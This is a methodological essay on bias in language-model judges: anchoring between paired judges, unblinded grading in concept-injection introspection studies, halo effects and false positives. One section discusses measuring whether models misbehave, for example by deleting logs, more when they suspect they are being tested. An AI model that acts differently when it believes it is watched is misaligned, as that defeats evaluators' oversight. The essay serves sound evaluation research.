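In some evaluation systems, two judges discuss a text and see each other's scores before revising their own. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested whether those scores act as anchors. They told one judge to be strict and the other to be lenient. Both scored a text from 1 to 5, then spent four rounds reading each other's scores and reasons and revising their own. The result was the average of their final scores. In a second version, the researchers hid the scores and replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder. They ran both versions with six models on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries that people had already scored.

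| | Essays, scores visible | Essays, scores hidden | Summaries, scores visible | Summaries, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final gap between the two judges | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Typical error against human scores | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Hiding the scores more than doubled the final gap between the judges, so seeing the scores had made them agree more closely. The small gap was therefore not a sign of reliable grading. With Qwen3.5-9B, the strict and lenient judges started a full point apart on the essays and ended in almost perfect agreement, but their typical error was 1.08 points, compared with 0.64 when the same model graded alone.

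Hiding the scores also made the results less accurate on average, probably because the strict judge dominated the discussion. The average essay score was 3.49 from people, 2.90 from the two judges with visible scores and 2.77 with hidden scores. The lenient judge's visible scores seem to have raised the result slightly, so one bias partly offset another. The comparison is imperfect because replacing every number in the judges' reasons may also have removed useful facts, such as a date that a summary got wrong.

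When Song and colleagues gave both judges the same neutral instructions and left the scores visible, the typical error fell to 0.73 on the essays and 0.69 on the summaries. Most of the added error therefore came from the strict instructions, not from the exchange of scores. Even so, a single judge that saw no other judge's scores did slightly better on average, with typical errors of 0.64 and 0.68.

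## Grading a model's reports about its own internal state

In experiments on introspection, researchers change something inside a model and ask the model whether it detects the change. They then test for a correlation between whether they made a change and whether the model's reply reports one. The researchers control the first variable exactly, but the second usually comes from a judge that grades the free-text replies. If the judge's prompt reveals what the researchers did, the judge's scores can correlate with the change even when the replies don't.

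### How researchers inject a concept

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers, a vector, to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In concept injection, the vector stands for a concept. For example, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a vector for "oceans" by recording a model's activations for the request "Tell me about oceans" and subtracting its average activations for the same request about 100 other words.

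The subject model then read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The prompt asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. They never reported one in 100 control trials with no injection.

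Some replies are easy to score. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 replied that it detected a thought about constellations, specifically Orion and the Big Dipper. Its reply after an injection of "secrecy" needs more interpretation: something "might be an injected thought", perhaps related to "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". A judge has to decide whether that counts as identifying "secrecy", and access to the right answer could affect its decision.

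### A detection effect that comes from the judge

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. Her subject model can't detect injections, but 5% of its replies in both groups claim an unusual thought. Her judge's prompt states whether each trial had an injection. The judge is more lenient on the injected trials and also counts ten ambiguous replies, such as "there may be a faint pull towards something", as detections. It therefore records 15 detections in the injected trials and 5 in the controls.

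The correlation between injection and detection is 0.17. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.03. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times, with the counts varying by chance around 15 and 5, she would get a significant result about 65% of the time.

Her control trials don't correct for this bias. Subtracting the control rate removes mistakes that the judge makes equally often in both groups, such as reading "I notice my usual thoughts" as a detection. But this judge is lenient only when it has information that there was an injection, so the subtraction leaves all ten extra detections in place. The control rate can even inflate the result. If information that there was no injection also led the judge to reject three of the five claims in the control trials, the count would be 15 against 2, and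 the p-value would fall to about 0.001.

A different control tests the subject model instead of the judge. Lindsey injected concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and found no increase in the rate of yes answers. This is evidence that injection doesn't make the model say yes to every question, but it can't rule out a lenient judge.

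### What the judges knew in three studies

Two other studies used similar experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports, mainly in the open model Gemma 3 27B. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The table shows what each judge received in addition to the reply.

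| Study | What the judge scored | What it knew about the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Whether the reply claims an injected thought | Nothing about the individual trial |
| Lindsey | Whether it claims one and names the concept | The injected word |
| Lindsey | Whether the model describes itself as thinking about the concept | The injected word |
| Lindsey | Which of ten words is closest to the reply | Ten words, without knowing which one was the injected word |
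| Lindsey | Whether the model says it meant a word that the researcher had put in its mouth | That word, but not whether there was an injection |
| *Mechanisms* | Whether the reply claims an injected thought | Nothing about the individual trial |
| *Mechanisms* | Whether it claims one and names the concept | The injected word |
| *Mechanisms* | Whether it names the concept after a forced claim of detection | The injected word, and that the claim was forced |
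| *Steering Awareness* | Whether the reply claims a detection, which concept it names and whether it is right | Whether there was an injection |

A result can be correct even if the judge wasn't blinded. How much the risk of bias matters depends on how large the effect is, how clear the replies are and what other checks the researchers made.

Lindsey's 20% figure comes from a judge that was given the injected word. The grading prompts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* allow some leniency by accepting "a closely related concept", but a reply fails if it mentions the concept before claiming to detect it. The reply must also pass a separate coherence check, in which the judge isn't given the word.

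The paper doesn't specify which prompt scored the control trials. They had no injected word, so the natural choice would be the prompt that asks only whether the model claimed a detection. In that case, the judge would have seen a word only in the injected trials. The comparison would still be demanding, because any claimed detection would count against the model in a control trial, while success in an injected trial also required naming the right concept.

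A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the whole result. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about ten successes. Three real successes in 50 injected trials, with none in 100 controls, would be a significant difference (p = 0.04 from Fisher's exact test). The difference would lose significance only if the judge had wrongly passed about eight of the ten replies. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the 20% comes from the best of many combinations, and picking the best tends to select lucky results.

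In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the main comparison is less exposed to scorer bias. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored detection without being told the injected word or whether the trial was injected or a control. Across 500 concepts, it found claims of detection in an average of 38.2% of injected trials and in none of the controls. The text of a reply could still reveal the condition, because strong steering can make a model repeat words or produce gibberish, and the judge's prompt mentions this. But the judge had instructions to score such replies as failures, so this clue should have lowered the detection rate.

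The researchers also tested Gemma's base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. The judge found claims of detection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected trials. If the judge could distinguish injected trials and scored them more favourably, it would probably have found a higher rate for them here too.

The same study's figures for naming the concept are more open to scorer bias, because the judge was given the injected word when scoring them. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that produces refusals, the share of trials in which the model both detected an injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Most of that increase doesn't seem to depend on lenient matching. Detection alone, which the judge scored without the word, rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, so the right concept accompanied about 43% of detections before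 the change and 38% after it. The researchers acknowledge that their judges may have systematic biases.

### A judge that knows the condition, checked by keywords

The judge in *Steering Awareness*, GPT-4o-mini, had the most direct information because it was told the true injection status for every reply. It recorded whether the reply claimed a detection, which concept the reply named and whether the report matched the truth. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the trained models, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven models claimed a detection in a control trial.

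Fonseca Rivera and Africa also ran a simple program on every reply. It searched for 13 patterns that indicate a detection, such as "anomaly detected", and 14 that indicate no detection, such as "no injected". The program used only the text of the reply, so knowledge of the condition couldn't affect it. Its results matched the judge's on more than 99% of replies.

The judge's knowledge that there had been an injection could therefore have raised the detection rate only slightly. A full evaluation had up to 484 injected trials and 125 controls, so a disagreement of 1% would be about six replies. Even if all six were injected trials that only the judge counted as detections, they would raise the detection rate by just over one percentage point. Two of the untrained models, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek 7B, had detection rates of 0.0%, so the judge was not counting replies as detections merely because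 it knew about the injection.

The program and the judge could still make the same mistakes, so the researchers read 200 replies themselves. They agreed with 97% of those classed as detections and 99% of those classed as non-detections. The three replies wrongly classed as detections used phrases like "I detect nothing". Correcting for errors at that rate would lower the best model's detection rate only from 95.5% to about 93%.

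Keywords worked well here because training had taught the models to reply in a few fixed forms, such as "I detect an injected thought about [concept]". They would work less well on the varied replies that Claude gave in Lindsey's experiment. These checks also cover only whether a model claimed to detect a thought, not whether it named the right concept. The judge could accept near misses, such as "affection" for "love", so the 71.2% for naming concepts is more exposed to bias than the 95.5% for detection.

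### Forced choice among decoys

In one of Lindsey's experiments, the judge assessed whether a reply matched the injected concept without knowing what that concept was. Lindsey injected a concept while the subject model read an unrelated sentence, and the model then gave the word that came to mind. The judge received this reply and a list of ten words, which contained the injected word and nine decoys drawn at random from the same set of concepts. It then chose the listed word most closely related to the reply.

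Leniency can't raise the score in this design, because the judge has to choose one word and doesn't know which is correct. If the reply has nothing to do with the injection, each of the ten words is equally likely to be the injected one, and the judge will be right 10% of the time on average. This holds even if the judge has favourite words, since a favourite is nine times as likely to be a decoy as the right answer. The list must be in random order, because if the injected word always came first, a judge that tended to choose the first word would produce a false effect.

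In 50 trials, a judge would get about five right by chance, and ten or more only about 2% of the time. All the models Lindsey tested did well above chance on a stricter version of the task, in which they also had to repeat the sentence correctly when asked. A program checked the repeated sentence for an exact match, so that part needed no judge.

Forced choice measures whether the model names the concept but not whether it detects an injection. The judge must choose a word even if the reply is "nothing", so detection needs a separate question, scored by a judge that sees neither the injected word nor the condition. The result also depends on the decoys. If the injected word is "trees" and the decoys include "denim" and "algorithms", a vague reply like "nature" will probably count as correct. Closer decoys make the test more specific. Fonseca Rivera and Africa wrote multiple-choice questions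 with options such as "Mars", "a planet" and "Venus", so that a rough idea of the concept is not enough to answer correctly.

In those questions the subject model chooses the answer itself, so scoring requires no judge. But steering might affect the model's choice of letter instead of its report. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from questions about social norms in which A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected", then assigned the letters to different answers. Under all five new assignments, the vectors shifted preferences more towards the original letters than towards the original meanings, on average over four models. On another dataset, the meanings had the larger effect. Concept vectors don't come from lettered answers, so they may not have this problem, but researchers can easily guard against it by shuffling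 the letters. In Lindsey's design, the judge chooses after the reply is complete, so the injection can't affect the choice directly.

### Scoring a reply against another trial's key

When replies are too long or too varied for a forced choice, a researcher can keep the ordinary prompt, which includes the injected word, and measure how lenient the judge is. She has the judge score each reply twice, once with its own word and once with the word from a different trial. For example, the judge might see a reply about the sea with the word "oceans" and later with the word "algorithms". The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the judge can't tell which word was actually injected. This is one form of the label-swapping tests covered later.

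Suppose the judge passes 30 of 100 replies with their own words and 12 with words from other trials. The 12 are the result of lenient matching or lucky guesses. Let m be the share of replies that really match. If the judge passes all of those and 12% of the rest, then:

m + 0.12(1 − m) = 0.30

This gives m = 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. If the judge had instead passed 28 replies with the wrong words, m would be less than 3%, and almost all of the result would come from chance and the judge's leniency.

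The researcher can make the estimate more precise by pairing each reply with many wrong words. Fifty concepts with one reply each give 2,450 wrong pairings. She can also get a p-value by randomly reassigning the words many times and counting how often the judge passes at least as many replies as it did with the true words.

Grading reports against wrong keys, meaning concepts taken from other trials, also reveals a subject model's favourite guesses. When a version of Claude Opus 4 with less training in refusal claimed to detect thoughts in control trials, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report apples. If apples are on the list of concepts, such a model will sometimes be right by luck, and its reports will match "apples" just as often when that key comes from another trial.

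The prompt for each control reply should also include a word from another trial, so that the judge can't identify injected trials by the presence of a word. No prompt may state whether its trial had an injection, because a judge that knows this may be more lenient with every injected trial, whichever word it sees. Comparing right and wrong words would not reveal that leniency.

Testing a judge with random wrong words can also miss leniency toward related words. A judge may accept "water" for "oceans" but reject it for "algorithms". Whether "water" should count depends on the rubric, but the researcher can test how the judge treats such cases by using related wrong words, such as "aquariums".

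### Steered answers scored by people who didn't know the condition

Gao and colleagues steered two Llama 2 chat models towards or away from hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). Three judges scored each of 918 open-ended answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. The judges had the rubric, the question and the answer, but not the strength or direction of the steering. Blinded human raters checked the judges' scores.

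Two volunteers who had no part in the experiments then scored 180 of the answers. They were blind to the model, the steering and the judges' scores. For the 17 answers on which they differed by three points or more, one of the study's authors, blinded in the same way, decided the score. For the rest, the researchers averaged the volunteers' scores.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Within one point |
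|---|---|---|---|
| The two volunteers | 0.930 | 0.920 | 82.2% |
| Judges and final human scores | 0.927 | 0.929 | 81.7% |
| Hallucination only | 0.962 | 0.964 | 78.3% |
| Refusal only | 0.881 | 0.863 | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy only | 0.943 | 0.934 | 81.7% |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger differences more heavily; 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with the final human scores about as well as the volunteers agreed with each other. That comparison slightly favours the judges, because most of the final scores are averages of two people's scores, and a third volunteer as reliable as those two should correlate with that average at about 0.95.

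For a study of steering, it matters more whether judges' and people's scores show the same effects. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect for each of 12 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. The estimates from the judges' scores correlated with those from the human scores at 0.887 and had the same sign in 10 of the 12 combinations. Each estimate used only ten questions, so some disagreement is probably due to chance. In the full set of answers, steering towards a behaviour raised the judges' scores by 1.60 points for hallucination and 1.11 points for sycophancy but had no clear effect on their scores for refusal. The human scores make it less likely that the two increases are artefacts of the judges. Neither the judges nor the volunteers knew which answers came from a steered model.

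## One judge scoring several qualities of the same text

Blinding a grader to the condition and the author doesn't prevent false correlations when the same grader scores both variables. Thorndike (1920) noticed this problem in ratings of army officers. Under the official rating plan, superiors rated physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, with strict instructions to rate each one independently.

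Scores for different qualities still rose and fell together. When one rater assessed 137 aviation cadets, his scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, figures that the manual *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats. For three other raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Eight raters' scores for general ability as an officer correlated on average at 0.67 with their scores for flying ability, although Thorndike expected at most 0.25. In ratings of teachers, voice and intelligence also correlated, at 0.63.

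Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even" and concluded that the raters thought of each person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this "halo" influenced every rating. The evenness supports this because real traits should be related to different degrees, whereas an overall impression that affects every rating equally adds the same amount to the covariance of every pair. This can happen without anyone telling the raters which traits ought to go together. But Thorndike estimated the 0.25 rather than measuring it, and without knowing the true correlation it is hard to tell how much of the observed one came from the raters.

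### Measuring halo in essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the same effect in models that grade student essays. The audit followed a plan fixed in advance and made 110,571 calls. It used two public collections, one of 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam and one of 1,400 English essays from a 2012 automated-scoring competition. Twelve judges from four providers scored every Portuguese essay three times. Eleven scored the English essays, because one model was withdrawn by its provider partway through.

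The design is crossed, meaning every judge scores every essay. Two judges' scores therefore can't differ because one judge received better essays, a constant problem in studies of human raters.

For each Portuguese essay, the judge gave five scores in a single reply, one for each of the exam's official competencies, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The raw correlations between these scores averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. The average was 0.64 in the human scores for the same essays. Sunkavalli doesn't treat these figures as halo, because students who argue well often write well too. The audit instead fitted a statistical model that predicts each score:

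log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives an essay the kth score on the scale, so the left side is the log-odds of that score against the one below it. θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the competency's difficulty, ρ is an adjustment for which of the three runs the score came from, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching the kth step of the scale.

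Halo appears in the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. Both residuals are +40. If a judge's residuals for different competencies tend to rise and fall together over many essays, something is raising or lowering all of its scores for an essay at once. The measure of halo is each judge's average correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies. The mean for the twelve judges was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

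This measure does not detect impressions that all the judges share. If fluent prose leads all twelve judges to give higher scores, the model treats the increase as higher quality, θ, and the residuals stay small. A researcher who used any one of those judges would still get a false correlation caused by fluency.

### One call for each quality

Sunkavalli then had the six cheapest judges score 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was small and was not part of the original plan, but it supports using separate calls, which people had recommended mostly on theoretical grounds.

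Scoring each quality in a separate call probably reduces halo for two reasons. When a judge gives five scores in one reply, the first score is already in its context when it produces the second, so it may act as an anchor, much as a score from an earlier round does. Random variation between runs can also push all the scores in one reply in the same direction. Separate calls remove both effects. But the essay itself can create the same impression in each call, which would explain why halo fell by only half.

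To avoid halo, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) scored one criterion at a time in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. This multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria but raised the cost by a much smaller factor. When they also ran the judges on whole rubrics, their main conclusions about how the judges compared in accuracy, cost and errors stayed the same. Halo is therefore a much greater risk when correlating one criterion with another than when comparing judges' accuracy.

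### Judges and trained human raters

The audit's plan included a test of whether judges show more halo than people. Judges initially seemed to, but they and the human raters scored different qualities of different essays in different languages. The judges averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays and the human raters averaged 0.15 on two sets of English essays, a difference slightly above the required margin of 0.10.

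Sunkavalli therefore had the eleven remaining judges score the same English essays for the same traits as the human raters, and put judges and people into one statistical model for each set. The result reversed:

| Essay set | Halo in the judges | Median judge | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

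On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either human rater. On set 8, two judges showed more halo than one rater but less than the other, and no judge showed more than both.

This doesn't establish that judges show less halo than people. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and notes that the second test was added only after the first test's result was known. The figures also depend heavily on which raters the statistical model includes. The same human raters' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model contained only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also contained the judges. One probable reason is that the eleven judges outnumber the two people, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. If a person likes an essay more than the judges do and scores every trait higher, the model counts the disagreement as that person's halo.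 The comparison may therefore understate the judges' halo relative to people's.

There is no good evidence here that replacing a model judge with a trained person would solve the problem. A person who scores both variables can create the same false correlation.

### Criteria that judges barely tell apart

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found much higher correlations in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users. A judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question. In the version they studied, the judge rated the model's answer against the baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, using a five-point scale from much worse to much better. It gave all six ratings in a single reply. Averaged over four judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations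 above 0.93. The prompt had told the judges not to mix criteria, but this seems to have worked no better than the army's instruction did.

The paper proposes two measures for diagnosing a benchmark of this kind. "Psychometric validity" combines three statistics:

- Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the scores for one criterion are across questions.
- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for all the scores. It divides the strength of a criterion's link to its own underlying quantity by its strongest link to any other. The researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, with a ratio of 1.5 counting as 0.5.
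- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, divides the average correlation between scores for different criteria by the typical correlation between scores for the same criterion. Near 1, a score for style is as closely related to scores for correctness as to other scores for style.

The combined measure averages the three over all criteria, with HTMT reversed so that higher is better:

validity = (alpha + rescaled cross-loading ratio + 1 − HTMT) / 3

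The average can hide a judge's inability to distinguish the criteria. A judge that is perfectly consistent but gives each text the same score on all five criteria has an alpha of 1 and an HTMT of 1. If its cross-loading ratio is also 1, which rescales to 0.27, its validity is (1 + 0.27 + 0)/3, or 0.42, which looks only mediocre. A researcher interested in correlations between criteria should look at HTMT separately.

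The other measure, "schematic adherence", is the share of the variance in the overall verdict that the five criterion scores explain. Feuer and colleagues fitted one regression with the five scores and another that added their squares and products, and used whichever explained more.

| Judge | Variance in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
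| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0 to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4 to 90.5% |

If one overall impression determined all five criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict very well, so a low figure in this table is not evidence against halo. GPT-4o-mini might have the lowest figure because it followed the rubric or because a strong overall impression shaped both its scores and its verdicts.

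Something else must explain the high figures. Software failed to extract between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores, depending on the setting, and the researchers recorded each failure as a tie, which may account for some of the mismatch. The prompt also asked judges to weigh the criteria differently for different questions. A single regression can't fully capture this, though the weights hardly matter when the criteria are almost interchangeable.

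### Telling halo from a real correlation

Some of the correlation is probably real, although values above 0.93 look like strong evidence of halo. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Even a perfect grader would give a model that can barely write a coherent answer low scores for correctness, completeness and style. The rubric also connects some of the criteria. According to the rubric, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, so a judge that followed it faithfully would give related scores for the two.

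Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations between ratings can't show that the halo effect exists, since people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. They therefore varied one quality and held the others constant. They filmed two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other, and showed each of 118 students one of the interviews. The students who saw the warm version liked him more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

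He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so the researchers showed 34 other students one version or the other without sound. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, so the difference in the first group's ratings of those qualities came from what they had heard. The first group also rated his accent higher in the warm version, but a silent film can't rule out that his accent was milder when he was friendly. Most of the students who were asked denied that liking him had affected their ratings.

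The same method is easy to use on written answers. A researcher could take 50 questions and write four answers to each: correct and fluent, correct and clumsy, wrong and fluent, wrong and clumsy. Correctness and fluency are unrelated by construction in these 200 texts, so any correlation between the judge's scores for them comes from the judge. If the fluent versions average half a point more for correctness than the clumsy versions with the same facts, fluency raises the judge's correctness score by half a point on average. The main difficulty is changing the fluency of an answer without changing its correctness, because clumsy wording can make a correct fact ambiguous.

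Scoring each quality in a separate call is a weaker test. Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and they concluded that scoring everything at once didn't cause the failures they report. But one would expect stable rankings both if some models are better at everything and if a judge forms the same impression in every call.

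A researcher can also use a different grader for each variable. This keeps one grader's particular biases from affecting both scores, but it doesn't remove errors that judges share. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, judges scoring on ordered scales agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so it may be better to have a person or a simple program score one of the two variables.

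### An illustration: suspicion of being tested and misbehaviour

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models misbehave more when they suspect they are being tested. She has 200 transcripts in which a model works through a task, and one judge reads each transcript and scores both the model's suspicion and its misbehaviour from 0 to 10. The two are unrelated, but some transcripts give the judge an impression that something is wrong, which raises both scores.

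As in the earlier example of clarity and accuracy, suppose each score would have a variance of 1 without the judge's impression, and the impression adds 0.25. Suppose also that half of the added variance is new in each call, while the other half comes from the transcript and is the same in every call, and that two different judges' impressions of a transcript correlate at 0.4. That is close to the correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

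| Design | False correlation | Significant with 200 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one call | 0.20 | 81% |
| One judge, separate calls | 0.10 | 29% |
| Different judges | 0.04 | 9% |
| Different judges reading different parts of the transcript | 0 | 5% |

The last row assumes that neither part reveals what is in the other. Without that split, even a separate misbehaviour judge would read the line "this looks like a test". If the model deleted a file, the judge might score the deletion more leniently because the model thought nothing was at stake, or more harshly because the model seemed calculating. Either would create a correlation whose direction the researcher couldn't know in advance.

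She should therefore have one judge score suspicion from the model's reasoning up to its first action that could count as misbehaviour. A different judge should score misbehaviour from a list of the actions and their results, without the reasoning. If misbehaviour means something specific, such as deleting a log, a program can record it instead. If the rubric depends on what the model intended, the second judge will need some of the reasoning, so she can remove the remarks about testing from copies of 50 transcripts and have the judge score both versions. The actions are identical, so any average difference in the misbehaviour scores comes from the remarks.

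*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) already uses part of this design. Its researchers compared several set-ups with human ratings, then chose judges that score only a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They kept the score for concerning behaviour in the same call as the scores for specific kinds of misbehaviour because it is meant to summarise them.

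Separating the scores can also hide a real relationship if one of them is very noisy. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored transcripts for bad behaviour and for how realistic the scenario was. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.63 and 0.75 for behaviour but between −0.04 and 0.15 for realism. If suspicion is as hard to score as realism, so that its reliability is 0.15 and that of misbehaviour is 0.70, a true correlation of 0.40 between them would appear as 0.40 × √(0.15 × 0.70), or 0.13. With 200 transcripts, the researcher would detect it less than half the time. If the disagreements are random, averaging five judges' suspicion scores would raise the observed correlation to about 0.23 and the chance of detecting it to about 90%.

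She could replace the suspicion judge with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. A probe can't share a judge's impression of the transcript, but it may not measure the same thing as the judge. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, across 1,000 prompts, a probe for evaluation awareness predicted a judge's scores no better than a random direction in the activations did. If the correlation with misbehaviour vanished when she switched to such a probe, she couldn't tell whether the judge's halo effect had produced the correlation or the probe had failed to detect suspicion.

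## False positives from judges that agree well with people

Before relying on a judge, careful researchers have people score a sample of the same texts. If the two sets of scores agree well, they often run their tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites published papers that do this and considers it the most dangerous of several common statistical mistakes in AI evaluation. Agreement is averaged over all the texts, so it can be high even when the judge makes a small error that differs between the groups being compared, which is enough to produce a false positive.

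In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the judge passed 90% of the old model's good replies but only 87% of the new model's, which turned a real gain of 2 percentage points into an apparent loss of 0.25. A judge equally accurate on both models would have shown a gain of 1.70 points. Good replies make up 65% of the new model's replies, so the three-point difference lowers its measured pass rate by 0.65 × 3.0 = 1.95 points, which changes the 1.70-point gain into the 0.25-point loss.

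This judge still correctly grades 91.9% of the old model's replies and 89.8% of the new model's. A researcher who pooled the replies would find 91% agreement and a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.81. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.61 count as "substantial" agreement and values from 0.81 as "almost perfect".

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much bias a given level of agreement allows. A judge that grades 95% of answers correctly can overstate one model's pass rate and understate another's by up to 5 points each. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their pass rates differ by more than 10 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their ranking would require agreement above 99% for every model.

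They also proved that an accurate judge can rank classifiers exactly backwards. Suppose a judge marks several yes-or-no classifiers by comparing their answers with its own, and each classifier is right wherever the judge is right. A better classifier is also right more often where the judge is wrong, but the judge marks each of those correct answers as an error. The best classifier therefore gets the lowest score.

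### Why the risk can rise with agreement

Arawjo simulated studies in which the groups had no real difference. The simulated judges ranged from nearly perfect to little better than chance, and some favoured one group by 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations. On a five-point scale, the larger bias is about a third of a point. Ordinary tests on the judges' scores gave these results:

| Type of score | Measure of agreement | False positives as agreement rises |
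|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa or intraclass correlation | Peak at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90, and return to 5% only above 0.99 |
| Continuous scores | Pearson correlation | Keep rising |
| Pass or fail | Cohen's kappa | Fall, but were still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81 |

A simple calculation shows why a judge that agrees better with people can be riskier. Suppose two groups of 200 answers are equally good, human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge favours one group by 0.3. Only the judge's random error varies:

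| Standard deviation of the judge's random error | Correlation with human scores | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 85% |

As with repeated grading, less random error makes a judge's bias easier to mistake for a real effect, but it also improves the judge's agreement with people. With ratings on a five-point scale, false positives become rare again when agreement is nearly perfect, because a judge that almost always gives the same whole number as a person can have little bias.

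This is no reason to choose a worse judge, because its random error would also hide real effects. The simulations varied bias and random error separately, but in practice better judges may have less of both. If so, the risk of false positives might fall as agreement rises.

### A false finding from six judges

Arawjo also produced a false finding from real scores. The data were 860 essays by US students learning English, each scored by two trained raters. Arawjo chose four topics with nearly equal average human scores, between 3.06 and 3.15 out of 5, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six models from six providers then scored every essay, and their average served as the judge's score.

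An imaginary researcher checks this panel against human scores for 30 random essays on each topic. Weighted kappa is 0.66, or "substantial" agreement, so she tests whether the panel's scores for all 860 essays differ by topic. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores in several groups, gives p = 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly. Essays on distance learning, for example, score 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

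The panel scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher than the raters did, and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower. That 0.21-point difference between two topics has little effect on a kappa calculated over all four. Choosing different essays for the check wouldn't have helped either. Across 300 random selections, the median kappa was 0.63, and the false finding stayed the same because the panel's 860 scores didn't change.

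Arawjo picked topics with nearly equal averages to make the point, so the example can't show how often this happens.

### How often models' labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this for text annotation in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, first with the human labels and then with the models'. The table shows how often conclusions based on three of the models' labels, and on random labels, differed from those based on the human labels.

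| Source of labels | Significant, but not with human labels | Not significant, but significant with human labels | Significant in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
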